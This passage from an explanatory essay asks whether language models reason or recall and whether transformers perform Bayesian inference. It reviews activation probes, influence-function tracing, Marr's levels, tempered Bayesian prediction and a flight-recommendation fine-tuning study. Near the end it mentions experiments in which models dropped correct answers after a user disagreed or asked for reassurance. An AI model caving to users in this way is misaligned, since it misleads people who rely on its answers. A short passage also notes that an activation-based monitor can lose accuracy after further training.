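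Researchers also hope to tell directly from a model's activity whether it is reasoning or recalling. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found that a single direction in Qwen3-0.6B's activity separated 200 mathematics problems from 200 factual questions with 99.75% accuracy. But a classifier that saw only which words each prompt contained was 96% accurate, so the direction may reflect little more than mathematical vocabulary. The labels also give only the type of question, not whether the model reasoned or recalled, since a model can recall the answer to a mathematics problem or work out a fact from other facts.

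The direction also changed in a version of the model that had undergone reinforcement learning on mathematics. A single direction still separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine with the original was only about 0.45. A monitor built on the original direction could therefore lose accuracy after further training.

### Tracing an answer to its training text

Researchers can also trace an answer back to the training documents that made it more likely. Influence functions estimate a document's effect without the retraining that the removal-based definition of memorisation requires. They calculate how an answer would change if one document counted for slightly more in training, using the model's gradients, which show how its predictions respond to small changes in its weights.

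*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used this kind of tracing to compare factual questions with reasoning questions. As the title indicates, it attributes the reasoning to procedural knowledge, which comes from documents that show how to solve a type of problem. For example, if a model has to find the slope of a line through two points, a document that works out the slope of a different line can help with the method but does not contain the answer.

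Applying such a method to new numbers counts as inference, but a model can also memorise an outline from a worked example, like the one for the toy problem. Tracing would find the same influential document in both cases.

Like the removal-based measure, tracing can miss a memorised fact that many documents repeat. Failing to find the answer in the influential documents is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than finding it there is of recall.

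## What a passed test says about a model's cognition

When a small transformer comes within 0.003 bits of the exact answer on unseen permutations, one could take the score as support for any of four claims. The table lists each claim and the evidence it would need.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model computes the right function on the tested range | Predictions that match the exact probabilities on a random sample of unseen cases |
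| It does so by a certain procedure | Errors where that procedure would make them, and answers that change as the procedure predicts when researchers alter the model's internal activity |
| Transformers can learn to do this | One transformer that learnt it from data, and the same result from other random starting weights |
| Large language models reason this way | The same tests and internal changes on large language models, using ordinary text |

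A high score is direct evidence only for the claim about the function.

### Function and procedure

The neuroscientist David Marr divided explanations of cognition into three levels. Xue and Rahnev, in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, illustrate them with the example of recognising a spoken word. The computational level is the problem to be solved, in this case identifying the word. The algorithmic level is the steps used to solve it, such as weighting and combining features of the sound. The implementational level is the brain circuits that carry out those steps.

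In the permutation task, the model must give each unused symbol the same probability. One algorithm for this eliminates every permutation that conflicts with the evidence, and another just crosses used symbols off a list. Attention heads and MLP layers might implement either.

Agarwal and colleagues state that their result concerns "the input-output function the transformer computes", which places it at the computational level. But they also present their tests as a way to tell genuine probabilistic inference from task-specific heuristics. Inference and heuristics are different procedures, and if both give the same probabilities, a perfect match cannot show which one the model uses.

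Xue and Rahnev describe the same mistake in psychology, where researchers who find that a Bayesian model fits people's behaviour are tempted to conclude that people apply Bayes' rule. They propose testing that conclusion separately, against rival models that do not use the rule. But the rival models often predict the same behaviour as the Bayesian one. Suppose a person has to judge whether a faint signal came from source A or source B. Signals from A average +1 and those from B average −1, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the sources are equally common, Bayes' rule favours A whenever the signal is above 0. Someone who compares the signal with 0, without calculating probabilities, will always give the same answer as someone who applies the rule.

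The two methods can be told apart when conditions change. If A becomes three times as common as B, Bayes' rule favours A whenever the signal is above −0.55. If the standard deviation also doubles, the threshold falls to −2.2. Xue and Rahnev therefore recommend testing all 64 combinations of four priors, four sets of rewards and four levels of contrast. In studies of people's confidence in what they see, models without Bayes' rule have so far fitted the data better, but the findings are preliminary.

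The permutation test used the same prior throughout, so it resembles the case where both methods put the threshold at 0. The Markov test comes closer to the recommended design because its tables change with every sequence.

### Acting as if

Psychologists have argued for years about how much it explains to say that people act as if they followed Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), by Matt Jones and Bradley Love, criticises attempts to explain behaviour from rational principles alone, without reference to mental processes. It compares them with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. Some Bayesian researchers replied that nobody holds this position, since their field already studies algorithms and compares rival models. Jones and Love's response to such comments, *Pinning down the theoretical commitments of Bayesian cognitive models* (2011), recommends research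 that combines rational principles with mechanisms.

In 2012, Bowers and Davis had a similar exchange with a group that included Thomas Griffiths. According to Xue and Rahnev's summary, the group held that Bayesian models explain why cognition is the way it is, not which algorithms it uses. On this view, finding a non-Bayesian algorithm would not refute the models, but a good fit would not be evidence of a Bayesian algorithm either. Even a rule of thumb that uses only the most informative clue can count as Bayesian inference with an extreme prior.

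For many predictors, a theorem guarantees that the "as if" description is true. Bruno de Finetti proved that if a predictor gives a sequence of coin flips, of any length, the same probability whatever their order, it behaves exactly as though it had a prior over the coin's bias and updated it by Bayes' rule. For example, a program that counts heads and tails, adds one to each count, and predicts in proportion to the results behaves as though it began with every bias equally likely, although its code contains no prior.

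Aswadi and colleagues rely on this theorem when they recover a model's implicit prior from the sequences it generates. In their simplest test, they trained a transformer on flips of coins, with every bias equally likely. After 32 flips with five heads, the posterior they recovered closely followed the exact one, whose mean is 0.18. With an empty prompt, they recovered the prior used in training.

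The method of Aswadi and colleagues recovers the prior that a model acts on, without showing that the model stores one. They conclude that the model encodes the prior and updates it by Bayes' rule, but the program with two counters would give the same results. Wei (2025), one of the three researchers, describes such a transformer as Bayesian by construction even though it never explicitly represents a posterior.

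Recovering a model's prior can still reveal more than a score does. In the urn task, the recovered posteriors showed the change from memorising to generalising, but comparing predictions for the next ball did not show it at the prompt length used. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on large language models.

Most evidence about large models shows only that they behave as if they were doing inference. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models often start with a biased expectation but broadly follow Bayes' rule as they see more flips. The flips affected their predictions more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors rather than faulty updating. But someone who chooses the prior after seeing the predictions can make many errors look like correct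 updating. The exception is predictions that depend on the order of the flips, which no choice of prior can justify.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) fitted formulas based on Bayes' rule to how models improve with more examples. These formulas fitted well, but so did formulas with no connection to Bayes' rule, so the paper calls the Bayesian interpretation only "compatible" with how the models behave.

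### When no hypothesis fits

Procedures that agree on familiar cases may differ when none of the hypotheses fits the evidence. The online note *A Research Question* gives a simple example with two symbols, restated here with coins. Every training sequence comes from one of two coins, one that lands heads two thirds of the time and one that lands heads one third of the time. After h heads and t tails, the odds in favour of the first coin are 2^(h−t) to 1 by Bayes' rule.

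Suppose the model is given flips of a fair coin. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the heads-biased coin, so the exact Bayesian prediction for heads is almost 2/3. The average log loss of that prediction is 1.085 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for the correct probability of 1/2. An even mixture of the two coins would give 1/2, but Bayes' rule usually puts nearly all the weight on one of them.

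*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) studied such situations in small experiments. The transformers settled on a single component less readily than they would have under Bayes' rule. The paper compares this with tempered Bayesian inference, which typically gives each piece of evidence less than its full weight. If each flip had a tenth of its full weight, the odds after the same 100 flips would be only 2 to 1, and the prediction for heads would be 0.56. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that transformers also behave like tempered Bayesian predictors on sequences longer than those in training.

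Ujváry and colleagues also found that transformers can still generalise when every hypothesis gives the evidence a probability of zero. This is harder to reconcile with Bayes' rule, because the posterior is then undefined. In the three-symbol example, no permutation sends both 1 and 3 to 2, so after seeing 1→2 and 3→2 every hypothesis would have a probability of zero, and these could not be rescaled to add up to 1. The transformers generalise by combining what they have learnt. To take an invented example, suppose all the training texts were either English in capitals or French in lower case. A French text in capitals would fit neither kind, but a model might continue it sensibly.

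Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no form of generalised Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain this behaviour. *Transcending Bayesian Inference*, an abstract about the same finding, suggests that the transformers learn general algorithms instead of only fitting the training mixture.

The words "based only on the training data" matter because a prior that included French in capitals would make the posterior well defined again, just as the prior behind ridge regression covers tasks absent from the regression models' training data. But if researchers can add hypotheses to the prior whenever a model does something unexpected, Bayes' rule no longer predicts anything.

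*Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations* (2024) attributes more to Bayes' rule, explaining many surprising generalisations by the posterior that a transformer has learnt to approximate. It also finds that predictions tend to converge on wrong answers when the true function lies outside the prior, and it does not settle how to tell in practice which functions a network's prior includes. So even the claim about the function holds only for the kinds of sequence in the test. The permutation test, for example, never gave the network contradictory evidence, so its result does not extend to sequences that contain it.

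### A language model that recommends flights

Looking inside a model can distinguish between procedures that give the same predictions. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) does this with a language model that recommends flights. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user preferred. The user has four hidden weights, for departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each weight is −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, so there are at most 625 hypotheses, and a program can easily calculate the exact posterior.

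The researchers compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The Bayes-trained version learnt from the exact Bayesian program's recommendations, and the choice-trained version learnt from the users' true choices. The researchers asked whether each version acts as Bayes' rule prescribes, represents the right beliefs about the user, uses those beliefs, and correctly turns them into a recommendation.

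| Agreement with the Bayesian program | Bayes-trained | Choice-trained |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own recommendations | 84% | 69% |
| After the researchers changed the model's internal belief | 77% | 52% |
| When a program made the recommendation from the model's belief | 86% | 78% |

Using linear probes, the researchers could decode beliefs about the user from the middle layers of both versions. To find out whether the models used these beliefs, they added a different one to the activations, such as a belief typical of users who dislike high prices, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and stayed the same when it should not. The Bayes-trained version usually passed this test, while the choice-trained one did little better than chance. In the upper layers, probes could still decode the belief, but changing it there no longer affected the recommendation.

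Adding the Bayes-trained version's beliefs to the choice-trained version raised its score in the second row from 52% to 61%, well short of 77%. The two versions therefore seem to differ both in their beliefs and in how they use them.

The researchers also tried to distinguish two ways of reaching the right belief: updating it after every round, or combining all the rounds at once. They tested each method by blocking the connections between tokens that it does not need. The Bayes-trained version's agreement fell from 84% to 68% when it could only combine the rounds at once, and to 56% when it could only update round by round. Its method is probably closer to combining the rounds at once, but neither description fits it well.

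*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) makes a stronger claim about much smaller networks. It traces their answers to a representation of belief shared across contexts and a step that converts it into posterior probabilities. It calls this mechanism genuine Bayesian inference for that task, but does not extend the result directly to large models.

### Competence and performance

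Competence is what someone is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. The choice-trained flight model shows how the two can differ. It agreed with the Bayesian program 69% of the time, but a program using the beliefs that probes read from inside the model agreed 78% of the time. The model therefore appears to hold information that it does not fully use, although some of the gain may come from the probes, because the researchers had trained them on the exact beliefs.

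*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) discusses a similar gap. Models that learn facts from name to description often fail when asked for the name from the description, though they do better when the prompt supplies the fact. The failure alone does not show whether the model has lost the information or cannot retrieve it. Wu suggests looking for the information inside the model and then altering the part that seems responsible for retrieving it. A prompt that produces the right answer is weaker evidence, because it may have supplied the missing information.

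People show the gap too. In *Why Bayesian brains perform poorly on explicit probabilistic reasoning problems*, Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022) point to growing evidence that the brain processes behind perception and decisions approximate Bayesian inference, yet people do badly when asked to solve a probability problem.

The distinction is easy to abuse, since one could excuse any failure as poor performance. The excuse is convincing when researchers can identify the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Phi-2's lower score on reworded school problems meets this standard, because the drop disappeared once a computer did the calculations. Good performance can also mislead when it comes from a shortcut that works only on the questions in the test.

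### The lower-bound argument

Agarwal and colleagues write in their discussion that a model that fails in a wind tunnel offers little evidence of genuine inference in natural language. Their conclusion makthe stronger claim that a model that cannot perform genuine inference in a wind tunnel "cannot do so in natural language". They also argue that the success of small transformers suggests similar structures may underlie reasoning in large language models. They call the wind tunnels a lower bound on what transformers can do.

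The stronger statement about failure assumes that anything capable of Bayesian inference in ordinary language could also manage it with random symbols. People are a counterexample, because they can infer from wet umbrellas in a hallway that it is raining, but few could track a five-state hidden Markov process in their heads. Ordinary language offers familiar ideas and repeated clues, which a wind tunnel is designed to remove.

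A model can also fail the test because of how it was trained. Small transformers failed to learn affine rules in one study, while others learnt similar rules from carefully prepared batches. These objections do not undermine the cautious statement, which is only that a model that fails the test has given little evidence of inference.

The argument from success assumes that the same kind of inference helps to predict text, that a large model learns no easier way to make the same predictions, and that networks with similar abilities develop similar structures. The third assumption is doubtful even for one small task, since some networks learnt modular addition by the clock algorithm and others by the pizza algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues call it an open question whether large models trained on natural text contain the structures they found.

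Success on these tasks shows that transformers can learn them. One example is enough to show this, and five runs of the Markov experiment from different starting weights gave nearly the same errors. The paper also claims that transformers are the minimal architecture with all the necessary abilities, but it compared only four kinds of network, which is not enough to establish that. Wu also interprets the results narrowly, as showing that a trained model can approximate Bayesian prediction in controlled tasks.

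Agarwal and colleagues also propose a measure for telling inference from recall. It is the entropy of the model's prediction divided by the surprisal of the context, which is the negative logarithm of the context's probability in the training data. On their account, a confident prediction indicates inference if the context is rare and recall if it is common.

But a model can also memorise a rare passage. Halfway through one of the random 64-token sequences that Morris and colleagues used, the surprisal is 352 bits, and a model that has memorised the sequence is almost certain of the next token, so the measure would count its recall as inference. The reported result is also puzzling. For the permutation task, the paper replaces the surprisal with the exact entropy, so a model that matches the exact entropy should have a ratio of 1, but the paper reports a ratio approaching 0.

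### Construct validity

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability its users think it measures. Scoring a model against exact answers does not guarantee this, because the score measures how far a prediction is from the right one, not which ability produced it.

One check is to change a detail of the test that shouldn't affect the answers. Wu cites Corr2Cause, a test of whether models can work out what correlations imply about causes. Models did well after training on the task, but their scores fell when the testers renamed the variables or reworded the descriptions. Names have no bearing on what causes what, so the original scores must partly have measured something other than causal inference. Another check is to compare results from different tests of the same ability, which should broadly agree.

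A test that is valid for people may not be valid for language models. Someone who solves an unfamiliar probability puzzle has probably not read thousands of similar ones, so we can expect them to solve others. A language model may have read thousands, so the same success does not justify that expectation.

A model's beliefs are also hard to measure from its answers. Wu describes experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed or merely asked for reassurance. A model that does this may have changed its belief, recalculated the answer or adopted a different role in the conversation, and the new answer does not show which.

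### Whether genuine reasoning comes in degrees

Requiring a model to reason without using anything it has stored would be unreasonable, because people cannot do that either. Most adults recall 7 × 8 but have to work out 47 × 38, using products they recall. *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* makes a similar distinction for networks between following a simple rule and comparing a new case with known examples. It finds that transformers lean towards one or the other depending on whether the information is in their weights or in the prompt.

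McDermott, who argued that even a lookup table might think, sees no easy way to separate trivial mechanisms from intelligent ones. He also mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal that a program passing Turing's test must also be of reasonable size, so that it has to compress what it knows about the world. Compression comes in degrees. A model that answers a million questions from a thousand stored items reuses each item far more than a model that needs half a million items.

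On Block's view, by contrast, copying a grandmaster's moves is not a weak form of skill at chess. Two things can also be connected by a series of small steps without being alike. Removing one grain at a time can turn a heap of sand into three grains, which are not a heap. Some series have a definite end point, as when the shortcut for six-digit addition became right for every sum.

The idea of degrees works well for a model's abilities, which can cover more or fewer cases, but less well for single answers, where researchers can sometimes find out what the model did. Even so, a single answer can depend on both inference and recall. In the Dallas example, the model used both a two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.
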